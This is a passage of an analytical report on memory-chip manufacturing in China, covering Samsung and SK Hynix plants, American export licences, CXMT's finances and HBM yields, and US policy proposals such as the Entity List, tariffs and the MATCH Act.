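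Official preference and American policy may each explain part of YMTC's gain. 凤凰网 attributes some of it to the licensing obstacles that have kept the Korean companies from modernising their Chinese plants.

### How much memory the Korean factories make

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, in north-western China. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and NAND in the north-eastern port of Dalian. Xi'an produces about 40% of Samsung's NAND, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). Estimates for SK Hynix are less consistent, with press reports in recent years putting Wuxi at roughly 40% of its DRAM and Dalian at 20% to 40% of its NAND.

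With these factories included, China produces much more memory than Chinese companies do. Samsung had 28% of world NAND revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so 40% of its output corresponds to about 11% of the market. The Dalian factory adds roughly 4% to 8%.

| NAND made in China | Approximate share of world revenue |
|---|---|
| YMTC | 13% |
| Samsung, Xi'an | 11% |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | 4–8% |
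| Total | 28–32% |

The calculation assumes that a chip from Xi'an sells for about as much as one from Samsung's Korean factories, which probably overstates the Xi'an chip's price a little. Even so, more than half of the NAND made in China seems to come from foreign-owned factories.

### The American permissions and their withdrawal

The October 2022 controls would have cut off Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China from much of their equipment, because the plants were already making chips that the rules class as advanced. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both companies a waiver within days. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with lasting permission under its Validated End-User programme, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

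A validated end-user is a company whose named sites may receive approved American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. A toolmaker could send an etching machine to Samsung's Xi'an factory under this status, but would have needed a licence to send the same machine to YMTC.

On 29 August 2025 the bureau announced that it would end these permissions. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the programme a loophole that favoured a few foreign companies, since no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The bureau said it intended to grant licences to run the existing factories, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

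The formal rule, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December. The bureau expected it to add 1,000 licence applications and 495 hours of paperwork a year, or about half an hour per application. That estimate covers the time to fill in the form, but not the months a factory may wait for an answer.

The day before the permissions expired, Reuters' sources said that Washington had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences covering equipment for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The licences kept the factories running and meant they did not have to apply for every shipment. But a company can't plan a factory around a one-year licence, because installing and perfecting a new production process takes longer than that.

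### Upgrades despite the policy

Samsung and SK Hynix are nevertheless raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* (Wang, 2026). Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips of about 200 layers to its 286-layer generation. It aims to process 5,000 wafers a month in the new generation by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix plans to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more.

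Samsung says it is not adding capacity, which may be true counting in wafers, as the industry usually does. But going from 200 layers to 286 lets a factory make up to 43% more memory from the same number of wafers. Some of that gain will be lost because taller stacks take longer to make.

The upgrades seem to conflict with the bureau's August 2025 statement. According to 권's account of a Reuters report, SK Hynix has permission to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian, but Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for either plant Washington had approved. Unless the permission predates the statement, the bureau has already made an exception to its policy.

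It has been less flexible about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to send more American equipment to Dalian and use the extra income to help pay for two NAND factories in New York State, which its American subsidiary Solidigm would build for about $45 billion. Solidigm made the New York project conditional on licences for the Dalian equipment. It dropped the project on 4 December 2026, when the licences had still not been granted, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of the newspaper's sources also blamed the weakening NAND market. With prices falling and a surplus forecast for 2027, Solidigm might have postponed the project even if the licences had been granted.

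### What makes a chip Chinese

Whether the Dalian factory's chips count as Chinese depends on the rule being applied. The factory is in China and belongs to a Korean company, but its name in the American rule that withdrew its permission was still Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), after the previous owner.

One example is a Samsung flash chip made in Xi'an and packaged elsewhere in China. Another is a Micron DRAM chip made in Japan and packaged at Micron's own plant in Xi'an.

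| Rule | What it tests | Samsung flash | Micron DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing ban, from December 2027 | The company | Allowed | Allowed |
| US tariff of 50% on bare Chinese chips | Usually where the chip was packaged | Tariff applies | Tariff applies |
| Chinese customs | Where the wafer was processed | Chinese | Japanese |
| CAC decision of 2023 | The company | Allowed | Barred from critical infrastructure |

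China's customs test for a chip's origin comes from guidance that the China Semiconductor Industry Association gave importers in April 2025. As a result, Chinese customs can classify a Micron chip as Japanese even though US customs would classify the same chip as Chinese.

The American equipment controls combine the two approaches. The licence requirement depends on where a factory is and what it makes, while the owner's nationality affects whether the government grants the licence. Congress may write the distinction between owners into law. The defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would press allies to tighten their own equipment controls but exempt existing factories whose owners have their headquarters and ultimate parent outside China and other countries of concern, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*.

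Whether to judge a memory supplier by its ownership or by the location of its factories depends on the danger. Ownership matters most if the danger is that sales will pay for the next generation of Chinese memory, because Samsung's profits from Xi'an don't go to YMTC. It also matters for tampering, although a Chinese employee or official could in principle interfere with a foreign-owned plant. Location matters more if the danger is a cut-off of supply. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters could not get finished parts out of its own plant in Dongguan after China blocked their export, and Samsung would have the same problem if China blocked exports from Xi'an. A buyer who switches from YMTC's flash to Samsung's may therefore remain just as dependent on China.

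### Which direction each government restricts

| | Sales to the other country | Purchases from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced processors, HBM, chipmaking tools and know-how | Tariff on bare chips, federal purchasing ban from December 2027 |
| China | Some critical minerals, Nexperia's parts for about a month in 2025, and a draft rule on memory technology | Micron products in critical infrastructure, price preference in government purchasing |

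The draft rule is the newest of these and closely resembles the American approach, which lets Apple buy a standard chip from YMTC but not send YMTC a drawing. It would require a licence to export the technology for bonding 3D NAND wafers, but not to export finished chips or drives, according to Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then joins them face to face. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's patents for their own future chips.

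Neither the United States nor China has come close to separating the two countries' chip industries. American companies can still buy ordinary memory from China. China has kept Micron out of some of its networks, but Chinese phone and car makers still buy from Micron, which still packages chips in Xi'an. Samsung says it is upgrading its Xi'an factory partly for American customers, so the United States is licensing tools for a factory in China that supplies American buyers.

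By 9 December 2026 Washington had reportedly not issued the equipment licences for 2027. A short delay would do little damage because installed machines keep working, but a long one would leave the factories short of spare parts and replacements. The world could probably manage with less flash from Xi'an and Dalian in a year of surplus. Losing DRAM from Wuxi would do more harm, because it might remove as much ordinary memory from the market as CXMT supplies.

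## CXMT's AI memory and the money from ordinary memory

CXMT sells almost nothing but ordinary memory, so those sales pay for its work on HBM, as critics of Western purchases say. But nearly all the money seems to come from Chinese customers, and by September 2026 CXMT had more cash than it appeared able to spend. While that lasts, Western orders would add little to its HBM work. They could matter more once memory prices fall, or if making ordinary memory starts to give CXMT the bonding skills it needs for stacked memory.

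### CXMT's accounts

The table uses figures from 金融界's *长鑫科技毛利率逼近茅台，手握2852亿现金被追问分红* (2026), which covers CXMT's November briefing for investors, and from 杨 (2026), in *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元*.

| Billion yuan | January–September 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269.0 | 118.7 |
| Net profit | 196.5 | 89.0 |
| Part of that profit belonging to CXMT's own shareholders | 132.0 | 54.4 |
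| Cash from operations | 254.8 | 123.6 |
| Research spending | 11.1 | 4.2 |

CXMT's nine-month revenue was about $40 billion, more than eight times the figure for the same months of 2025. The loss attributable to its shareholders in that earlier period was 5.3 billion yuan. A third of this year's profit belongs to outside investors in CXMT's subsidiaries. Research spending rose 73% but fell from about 20% of revenue to 4% because revenue grew much faster.

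At the end of September CXMT held 285.2 billion yuan (about $43 billion) in cash, enough to build two $20 billion memory factories. Shareholders at the briefing repeatedly asked for dividends. The managers said research and new capacity came first, and they gave no date for a payout.

CXMT, whose Chinese name is 长鑫科技, listed its shares in Shanghai in July. Its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), set out plans to raise 29.5 billion yuan: 7.5 billion to upgrade production lines, 13 billion for newer DRAM technology and 9 billion for research on future DRAM. None of the three projects has HBM in its name, although an upgraded line can make dies for HBM as well as for DDR5. The sale raised about twice the planned amount, 57.6 billion yuan after costs, or 66.3 billion if the banks used their full option to sell extra shares.

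CXMT took in at least 312 billion yuan from the share sale and nine months of operations, and still had 285 billion at the end. Its spending on factories, debt repayments and other uses, minus any new loans, was therefore only about 27 billion yuan more than the cash it held at the start of the year. Some of the remaining cash may be set aside for buildings or machines it has already ordered. Even so, a company desperate for money to expand would not normally have this much cash left.

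CXMT depended on the state to get this far. Akhter (2026), a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, says in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* that private investors would not fund CXMT at first, so the city of Hefei did. Akhter adds that the company lost $1.2 billion in 2024, while memory prices were rising. State money also went into the listing, in which national long-term funds, suppliers and customers together bought 14.4 billion yuan of shares, a quarter of the initial offering, according to 证券时报's *长鑫科技：有序拓展海外市场*.

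#### Sales outside China

CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, told investors in July that 57.21% of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the mainland, down from 79.95% in 2023, 证券时报 reported. The 2025 share falls to 2.79% without Hong Kong, according to 郑, 李 and 刘 (2026) in *美韩巨头如果杀回马枪，长鑫科技抢下的地盘能守住吗？*, so Hong Kong accounted for about 54% of revenue.

CXMT sells mainly through distributors, who pay before delivery. Electronics distributors often take goods in Hong Kong and send them on to factories in mainland China, so most of the 54% probably ended up in Chinese phones and computers. Neither figure is broken down by the brand of the finished product, but Western brands' share in 2025 was probably small, since HP and Dell were only testing the chips in early 2026.

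郑 and colleagues also break down 2025 revenue by product. Phone-type memory brought in 66.43%, and the DDR memory used in PCs and servers brought in 31.87%. That leaves 1.7% for everything else, so HBM can't have covered its own costs.

### CXMT's HBM by late 2026

CXMT began developing HBM3E, the generation before the newest one on sale, as early as 2024. By the end of August 2026 it was making small quantities in "risk production", which means running wafers before the process has passed all its tests, as The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were already trying out the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

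The most detailed evidence comes from *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026). Two people familiar with the plans said that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent several Chinese AI chip designers samples of a standard version and a version modified to improve the yield. One source expected limited production within two months. CXMT does not appear to have announced volume production by early December.

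In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, one source told Reuters. A full-speed HBM3E stack can move about 1,230 gigabytes per second, 50% more than HBM3's 819. Samsung, meanwhile, is selling HBM4 and has sent customers samples of HBM4E.

Chinese buyers may accept slow, expensive HBM because they have so few alternatives. Since the December 2024 controls, they have bought foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have held back their production. Zhang reports that analysts still count HBM among the limits on China's AI chip output, along with packaging and manufacturing capacity.

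### How DRAM becomes HBM

HBM production starts on the same equipment as DDR5. The factory prints memory cells on a wafer, using masks that leave space on each die for vertical wires and for many more data connections. Experience making ordinary DRAM helps most at this stage.

The factory then makes the vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It etches narrow holes, typically about 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep, lines them with insulation, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat. Each die in CXMT's eight-layer stacks has 3,000 vias, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short article on a Hungarian hardware site. A gap in the copper or a crack in the insulation can ruin the die.

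Next, workers glue the wafer to a temporary support and grind away its back until the copper shows. Grinding reduces the wafer from about 775 micrometres thick to around 50, thinner than most human hair. This is necessary because eight memory dies and a base die have to fit into a package less than three quarters of a millimetre high. Silicon this thin bends and chips easily.

A machine then cuts out the dies and stacks them with tiny bumps of solder between them. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack in an oven, then fills the gaps with liquid resin. CXMT is rumoured to use the same method, but ChinaTalk notes that this is unconfirmed.

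Manufacturers test the dies before stacking, because one bad die can spoil seven good ones. They then test the finished stack for speed and heat. If each of eight dies has a 95% chance of surviving the stacking, about 66% of the stacks will work (0.95⁸). At 82% per die, only about 20% will.

| Step | Does ordinary DRAM production improve it? | American controls on the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Making the wafer | Yes, directly | Licence needed to supply an advanced-node factory, and no EUV machines |
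| Vertical connections | Partly, through general skill in etching, filling and polishing | As for the wafer, plus countrywide controls on some HBM equipment |
| Thinning | Partly, because phone memory also uses thin dies | Fewer specific controls |
| Stacking | A little, because phone memory is stacked but usually wired at the edges | Fewer specific controls |
| Testing | Partly | Fewer specific controls |

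The rule on advanced-node factories generally does not cover sites that only package and test chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies make much of the equipment for those steps. American controls therefore most restrict the steps that make the wafer and the vertical connections. CXMT evidently has enough machines to make HBM samples, but it may not have enough for large-scale production, or the best machines for raising its yield.

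### Whether Western orders would pay for HBM

Akhter argues that Western customers would give CXMT, a state-backed company, both money and time to move up from commodity memory to HBM. For this to happen, their orders have to bring in money that CXMT would not otherwise have. CXMT then has to spend that money on HBM and produce HBM it couldn't have made without it.

When CXMT's factories are full, a Western order mostly replaces a Chinese one and brings in little new money. CXMT gains only if HP pays more than Lenovo would have, or if a long contract leads it to build a factory it would not have built for China alone.

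CXMT would probably spend part of any extra money on HBM. Its managers say research and capacity take priority when they spend cash, and Akhter reads the prospectus as showing that CXMT plans to make HBM. But *拆解长鑫招股书* (锦缎, 2026), an analysis for Chinese investors, describes CXMT's plans for the money from its share sale as restrained. The same upgraded production line can serve both HBM and ordinary memory, so it would be hard to tell afterwards which one a particular sum had paid for.

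The weakest part of the argument is the claim that more money would produce more HBM. Extra money might well have helped in 2025, because CXMT was still making losses for most of the year. But in late 2026 CXMT has enough cash to cover research at the current rate for about 19 years. It could also raise about 25 billion yuan by selling new shares worth 1% of its market value, which was 2.51 trillion yuan on 18 November.

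State support also makes Western money less important. Akhter writes that CXMT can sell below cost indefinitely because the state backs it. If that's right, the state could also pay for HBM, with or without Apple's orders. The argument that Western money matters is stronger if state support has limits, as it did for Germany's Qimonda and Japan's Elpida, two memory makers Akhter mentions that collapsed after receiving public money.

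A fall in memory prices would make the funding argument stronger. 锦缎 expects the current boom to peak between late 2027 and early 2028. CXMT might then have idle machines and much smaller profits, and foreign orders would bring in money that Chinese customers were not offering. If HP or Apple begin relationships with CXMT now to secure supply, those relationships could become a source of funds later. But CXMT will enter any downturn with cash saved from the boom, which it did not have in 2024.

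### A model of 30 billion yuan in Western orders

Suppose Western companies buy 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) of ordinary memory from CXMT in a year. That's about half of what Apple's devices for China might need at recent prices, and about 6% of CXMT's sales at its third-quarter rate. The model uses these assumptions:

- CXMT keeps 75% of any additional sales as net profit, as it did in the third quarter.
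- If orders merely replace Chinese ones, only a higher price adds to profit, and CXMT pays about 10% of the gain in tax.
- If money is the constraint, CXMT invests all the extra profit.
- If tools are the constraint, it can usefully invest only a tenth, on experiments and Chinese-made equipment. This fraction is a guess.

| Billion yuan a year | Extra profit | Extra investment if money is the constraint | Extra investment if tools are the constraint |
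|---|---|---|---|
| Orders fill idle capacity | 22.5 | 22.5 | 2.3 |
| Orders replace Chinese ones at a 10% higher price | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Orders replace Chinese ones at the same price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a fifth of the investment went to HBM, HBM would receive 4.5 billion yuan a year under the highest figure and at most 0.5 billion in the middle case. Even the full 22.5 billion is only about 17 days of CXMT's operating cash flow in the third quarter. The range is wide mainly because it depends on whether CXMT has idle capacity. It has almost none now, so the situation in late 2026 is closest to the two lower rows and the right-hand column, with an effect of 0.2 billion yuan or less.

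The model probably understates how much money can ease a shortage of tools over several years by paying for substitutes. In September, CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, answered a question about Chinese lithography machines by saying that the company was concentrating on developing and testing a domestic supply chain (张, 2026, *长鑫科技业绩说明会回应国产光刻机、与苹果合作进展*). An unnamed Chinese company has reportedly begun making an immersion lithography machine, the type that prints most of CXMT's finest layers. A customer willing to test imperfect machines on real wafers is valuable to a toolmaker, but CXMT can already afford to be that customer.

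### Whether ordinary memory teaches HBM

Experience making ordinary DRAM has clearly improved CXMT's wafers. Zhu told investors that successive process generations had raised output per wafer, and that sales volume of its main DRAM products grew 83.98% a year between 2023 and 2025, as 钛媒体's *长鑫科技：2023年至2025年主要DRAM产品销量的年均复合增长率高达83.98%* reports. At that rate, volume in 2025 was about 3.4 times its 2023 level. CXMT also attributes part of this year's fall in costs to better yields. HBM dies benefit too, because the same equipment and many of the same engineers make their cells.

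However, CXMT learned most of this from Chinese customers. 郑 and colleagues cite industry sources who say its memory is in more than 30% of Chinese-brand Android phones, not counting Huawei's. CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X matches the advertised speed of its rivals' main products. ChinaTalk argues that these customers already push CXMT beyond the minimum standards, so qualifying as an Apple supplier would help only a little.

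Apple could still teach CXMT something about consistency, since it needs tens of millions of parts that behave almost identically. But without a licence, Apple's engineers could do little more than report which chips failed. Apple's approval might help CXMT's sales more than its engineering. Akhter quotes a Citi analyst who called even Apple's interest "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". An HBM buyer such as Cambricon doesn't need that endorsement, because it can test CXMT's stacks itself and has few other suppliers.

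How much ordinary production helps HBM also depends on the stage of production at which CXMT loses most of its HBM. HardverFokusz.hu appears to put the yield at 30% in wafer-making and 70% in stacking, which gives a combined yield of 21%, close to the lower figure from Reuters' sources. If the split is accurate, CXMT loses far more in wafer-making, where experience with DDR5 ought to help. But the site gives no source for the split, and Reuters did not report it.

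Even a 30% yield in wafer-making would not show that more DDR5 orders would fix the problem. CXMT could hardly earn a gross margin of nearly 90% on ordinary memory if it were throwing away 70% of those chips. The low yield would more likely come from features specific to HBM dies, such as their vertical connections or required speed. More DDR5 production would improve the parts of the process that CXMT already does well.

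### Whether ordinary memory draws wafers away from HBM

Western orders might even slow CXMT's HBM production if, as ChinaTalk argues, profitable DDR5 draws wafers away from it. ChinaTalk expected CXMT to use 20% of its capacity for HBM in 2026 and would count a drop to 15% as a win for the United States.

Moving those five percentage points of CXMT's capacity to DDR5, or 15,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month, would deprive China of the memory for roughly 390,000 AI processors a year. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures that Zhang reports. The 390,000 estimate assumes that a wafer holds 550 HBM dies, a stack uses eight of them, a quarter of the stacks work, and an AI processor needs eight stacks. Each wafer would then yield about 17 good stacks, enough for just over two processors.

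The same calculation suggests that CXMT never came near 20% this year. Even if three quarters of the stacks failed, 60,000 wafers a month would supply about 1.5 million processors a year. CXMT was only about to begin limited production in late October, so it can't have been making HBM on that scale. It may still aim for 20%, but so far it has few HBM wafers for Western buyers to draw away.

ChinaTalk also estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM when its yield approaches 60%. If we ignore the extra cost of stacking, the break-even yield is the revenue from a DDR5 wafer divided by the revenue from an HBM wafer on which every stack works. A break-even yield of 60% therefore means that a perfect HBM wafer would earn 1.67 times as much as a DDR5 wafer.

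If DDR5 prices rise by half and HBM prices don't change, the break-even point rises to 90%. 锦缎 reports that ordinary DRAM prices rose to about 4.5 times their earlier level between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, faster than HBM prices. This suggests that 60% is now too low and that CXMT has even more reason to prefer DDR5.

High HBM prices in China could make up for CXMT's low yields. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would break even if it could charge 2.4 times the HBM price assumed in ChinaTalk's estimate. That would be far too high in South Korea, but Chinese companies reportedly pay several times the normal price for smuggled stacks. CXMT may therefore make a profit on HBM at yields that would cause SK Hynix heavy losses, at least until Chinese buyers have other choices.

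ChinaTalk put CXMT's yield at no more than 40% until the end of 2026, but warned that the figure came from industry rumours. Both this estimate and Reuters' are well below 60%, though they may not measure the same thing, because ChinaTalk's figure is for the vertical connections and Reuters' sources seem to mean finished chips.

CXMT is going ahead with HBM anyway, which is the best evidence against the idea that profits from ordinary memory will keep it away. The Chinese government wants Chinese AI processors, and CXMT's customers can't get enough memory for them. CXMT also knows that its yields will improve only if it makes HBM and finds out what goes wrong. ChinaTalk itself calls the idea that CXMT would give up HBM altogether "ludicrous". Western orders would more likely displace DDR5 for Xiaomi than HBM for Cambricon.

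ChinaTalk suggests that such displacement could also hurt SMIC, because a Chinese company that can't get memory for its product has no reason to order a logic chip either. SMIC reported weaker orders for this reason, according to the essay. But its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, so any damage is hard to see in its sales.

### Custom stacked DRAM

CXMT may also try to get around its weakness in HBM with custom DRAM that is bonded directly to a logic chip, whereas standard HBM sits beside the processor. Data then travels a very short distance over many connections, so each connection can be slower. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, relays a South Korean report that Chinese companies have made several sample chips of this kind and are working on projects with customers. Samsung and SK Hynix have been more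 cautious, partly because they earn so much from their existing products.

Nobody yet knows whether such memory would match HBM in AI processors, what it would cost or how many of the chips would work. Export controls would still constrain CXMT, because it would need accurate bonding machines and wafers from advanced-node factories. But it might avoid some of the equipment for joining separate HBM dies, and it could design the memory and the processor together instead of copying a standard that its rivals perfected years ago.

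CXMT's next DRAM design, which uses the compact 4F² cell and bonds a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, could bring ordinary and AI memory closer together. *长鑫科技业绩会回应新工艺、长期供货协议、业绩预期等问题* (张, 2026) reports that the first product to use it will be a DDR5 server module, with samples due by the end of 2026. Cao Kanyu, CXMT's chief executive, would not predict when volume production might start.

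If the design succeeds, CXMT will practise wafer bonding on ordinary memory that any server maker can buy. That would make the learning argument considerably stronger than it is for today's DDR5, since CXMT learns little about stacking from making it. Western laptop orders would still contribute little at first, because CXMT plans to use the design in servers before other products.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

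The most useful evidence would be a breakdown of CXMT's investment between ordinary memory and HBM, but CXMT does not publish one. Its cash balance is a rough substitute. If the balance keeps growing while HBM output stays small, CXMT does not lack money. If CXMT spends the cash quickly and borrows again while expanding HBM, the funding argument becomes much more convincing.

Yields for each production step would help test the learning argument. An independent laboratory could learn something by opening a finished stack, but only CXMT knows how many stacks it discards and at which stage. If its HBM yield rose soon after a new DDR5 process matured, with no new stacking equipment, ordinary production would account for much of the gain. If the yield rose only after new etching or bonding machines arrived, the gain would be due to those machines.

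The clearest test of the wafer-diversion argument will come when ordinary DRAM prices fall. If profits guide CXMT's choices, it should then move wafers into HBM, which would mean that today's high DDR5 prices had delayed its HBM programme. If HBM output keeps growing at the same pace as before, Chinese policy and the available equipment probably determined that pace.

The terms of a Western purchase would matter more than its total value. An ordinary order at the market price gives CXMT little that it can't get from Lenovo. A large advance payment, a promise to buy through a downturn or a contribution to a new factory would give it money when other customers might not.

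## Proposals to close the gap

On 14 July 2026, while Apple was seeking an assurance that CXMT would stay off the Entity List, two members of Congress, John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requesting a fast review of CXMT for the list and tighter restrictions on YMTC. They also wanted to keep both companies' memory out of some American systems and allied supply chains, according to the House Select Committee on China. The Commerce Department does not appear to have adopted any of these measures by early December.

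In their letter, the two lawmakers asked for a ban on buying Chinese memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure. This is narrower than the import ban described in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026), and HP could still use CXMT's chips in home laptops. The lawmakers suggested an executive order or an agency directive, but either would bind private buyers only if a statute authorised it.

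A week later the committee's senior Democrat wrote to Lutnick with a different complaint, that the administration's approach to the shortage would raise prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese memory (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). On that view, companies turn to CXMT because Washington has done too little about supply.

### Why CXMT is not on the Entity List

Akhter writes that the government removed CXMT from a draft of additions to the list in 2024. Akhter also writes that the company has since cleared the interagency review for a listing, but the department has not published one. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the department had drawn up a new group of Chinese chipmakers to list, including CXMT, and that some officials wanted to wait because a listing could damage trade talks with Beijing.

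The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have explained the delay. Trade talks are a plausible reason, because the administration already made one concession on the list when it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the November 2025 trade deal. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats, worried about further concessions, pressed President Trump over export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. CXMT does not appear to have been added to the list since.

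### What "undermine" can mean

HP does not evade the export controls when it buys DDR5 from CXMT, because the controls restrict what goes to CXMT and HP sends only money. People who say that such purchases undermine the controls sometimes mean that the buyers are evading them. Smuggling HBM into China would be evasion, and so would moving a machine from an old DRAM line into an advanced factory next door.

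Others mean that the trade works against the purpose of the controls even though everyone obeys them. The controls are supposed to slow China's production of AI chips, and income or experience from ordinary memory could speed it up. That effect looks small while CXMT has more cash than it can easily spend.

A third complaint is that American buyers may come to depend on China for chips. The controls don't solve this problem, but they were not designed to. A tighter limit on DRAM cell size, for example, would not stop anyone from buying the finished chips.

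The five main proposals therefore do different jobs.

| Proposal | Legal power | What it would stop | What could continue | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List CXMT | Export Administration Regulations | Unlicensed American goods and know-how for any CXMT site | Buying CXMT's memory | Toolmakers, and memory buyers if output fell |
| Ban imports or use | Commerce's powers over foreign information technology, or a new law | Chinese memory in products sold or used in the United States | Sales in other countries | Device makers and their American customers |
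| Tax chips inside finished goods | Section 301 or Section 232 | Nothing outright | Anything on which the importer pays | Importers and their customers |
| Widen equipment controls | Existing export powers, or the MATCH Act | More tools, parts and servicing | Buying Chinese chips | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, and memory buyers |
| Allow purchases only for China | A condition attached to a ban, or an informal promise | Chinese memory in products for other markets | Chinese-market iPhones and laptops | Companies using the chips elsewhere |

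### Listing CXMT

Akhter supports listing CXMT and offers two precedents. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM company, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018, while SMIC has kept operating since its listing in 2020. CXMT looks much more like SMIC, because it has working factories and plenty of cash, whereas Jinhua was only starting up when American engineers left. YMTC, which was also listed, has since become the world's third-largest NAND maker by volume.

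CXMT's advanced factories already need licences for American goods, so a listing would matter most at its other sites, such as plants that only package and test chips. CXMT could still buy much of the equipment for those plants from Japan and South Korea.

Akhter also cites Apple's YMTC plan, but Apple reportedly froze it before the listing, so it is poor evidence about what a listing does.

### Banning imports or use

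One option is to use the power under which the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software. The department used it again in early 2025 to issue a rule that shut most Chinese carmakers out of the American passenger market, because sensitive driver data could reach China. The new defence bill would write a ban on Chinese vehicles into law until at least 2042 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

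That case would be harder to make against a bare DRAM chip than against a finished drive with a Chinese controller and firmware. Congress could avoid the problem by naming the suppliers itself, as it did in the federal purchasing ban.

The geographic reach of a ban would matter more than the list of products. HP already keeps CXMT's memory out of its American laptops, so a ban on American sales would affect it little at first. Module brands would be affected more, because they sell the same part everywhere. A ban on purchases by American companies anywhere in the world would force HP and Apple to stop using the chips in products for Europe and China too, while Lenovo, Asus and Acer could keep using them for those markets. CXMT would lose little, because it could sell the same memory to the Asian companies.

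### Taxing chips inside finished goods

The 50% tariff applies to Chinese chips imported on their own but not to those inside finished goods such as laptops. The US Trade Representative could try to extend its Section 301 case to cover them. The president could also use Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds. In 2025 the administration used Section 232 to put tariffs on the steel and aluminium content of many manufactured products.

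For memory, such a tariff would work almost like a ban. On 16 gigabytes of DRAM worth $243, a 50% rate comes to $121.50, and no PC maker would pay that if Korean memory cost the same. For legacy logic it would raise very little money. The 97 companies in the Commerce Department's survey used about $111 billion of chips, of which 1.3% by value were Chinese:

$111 billion × 1.3% × 50% = about $0.72 billion.

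That is the most the tariff could collect from these companies, even if every product containing the chips entered the United States. The revenue has to be weighed against the cost of tracing the chips, which many of the companies could not do. Customs would have to choose a rule for unidentified chips. If it treated them as Chinese, companies would pay the tariff when their suppliers refused to disclose where the chips were made. If it treated them as foreign but not Chinese, importers would have a good reason not to ask their suppliers about the chips' origin.

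### The MATCH Act and wider equipment controls

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict Chinese chip production but not Western purchases of Chinese chips. Negotiators included a version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defence bill, whose text is dated 8 December. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by 9 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week, after which the bill would still need Senate approval and the president's signature.

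In April 2026, senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that negotiators had softened the Act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The final law may be narrower than the version introduced in April.

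#### Tools and factories

The April bill would require countrywide controls, which means licences for any destination in China with a policy of refusing them. They would cover tools that China can't make well enough and in sufficient volume, defined as 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern together. Whatever officials decided on that test, the controls would have to include:

- everything that already needs a licence for the whole country
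- all deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines
- tools that etch and fill the through-silicon vias in HBM
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- equipment for depositing cobalt

A House amendment later removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. That helps YMTC, since NAND makers want these tools to etch through hundreds of layers.

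Including every immersion machine would be a large change, because today's rules depend partly on the machine's accuracy and the buyer. Rep. Baumgartner's office confirms in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that the ban was meant to apply to legacy chips as well as advanced ones. Factories use immersion machines at 28 nanometres, so the Act could slow the growth of the Chinese capacity that foreign makers of ordinary chips have been turning to.

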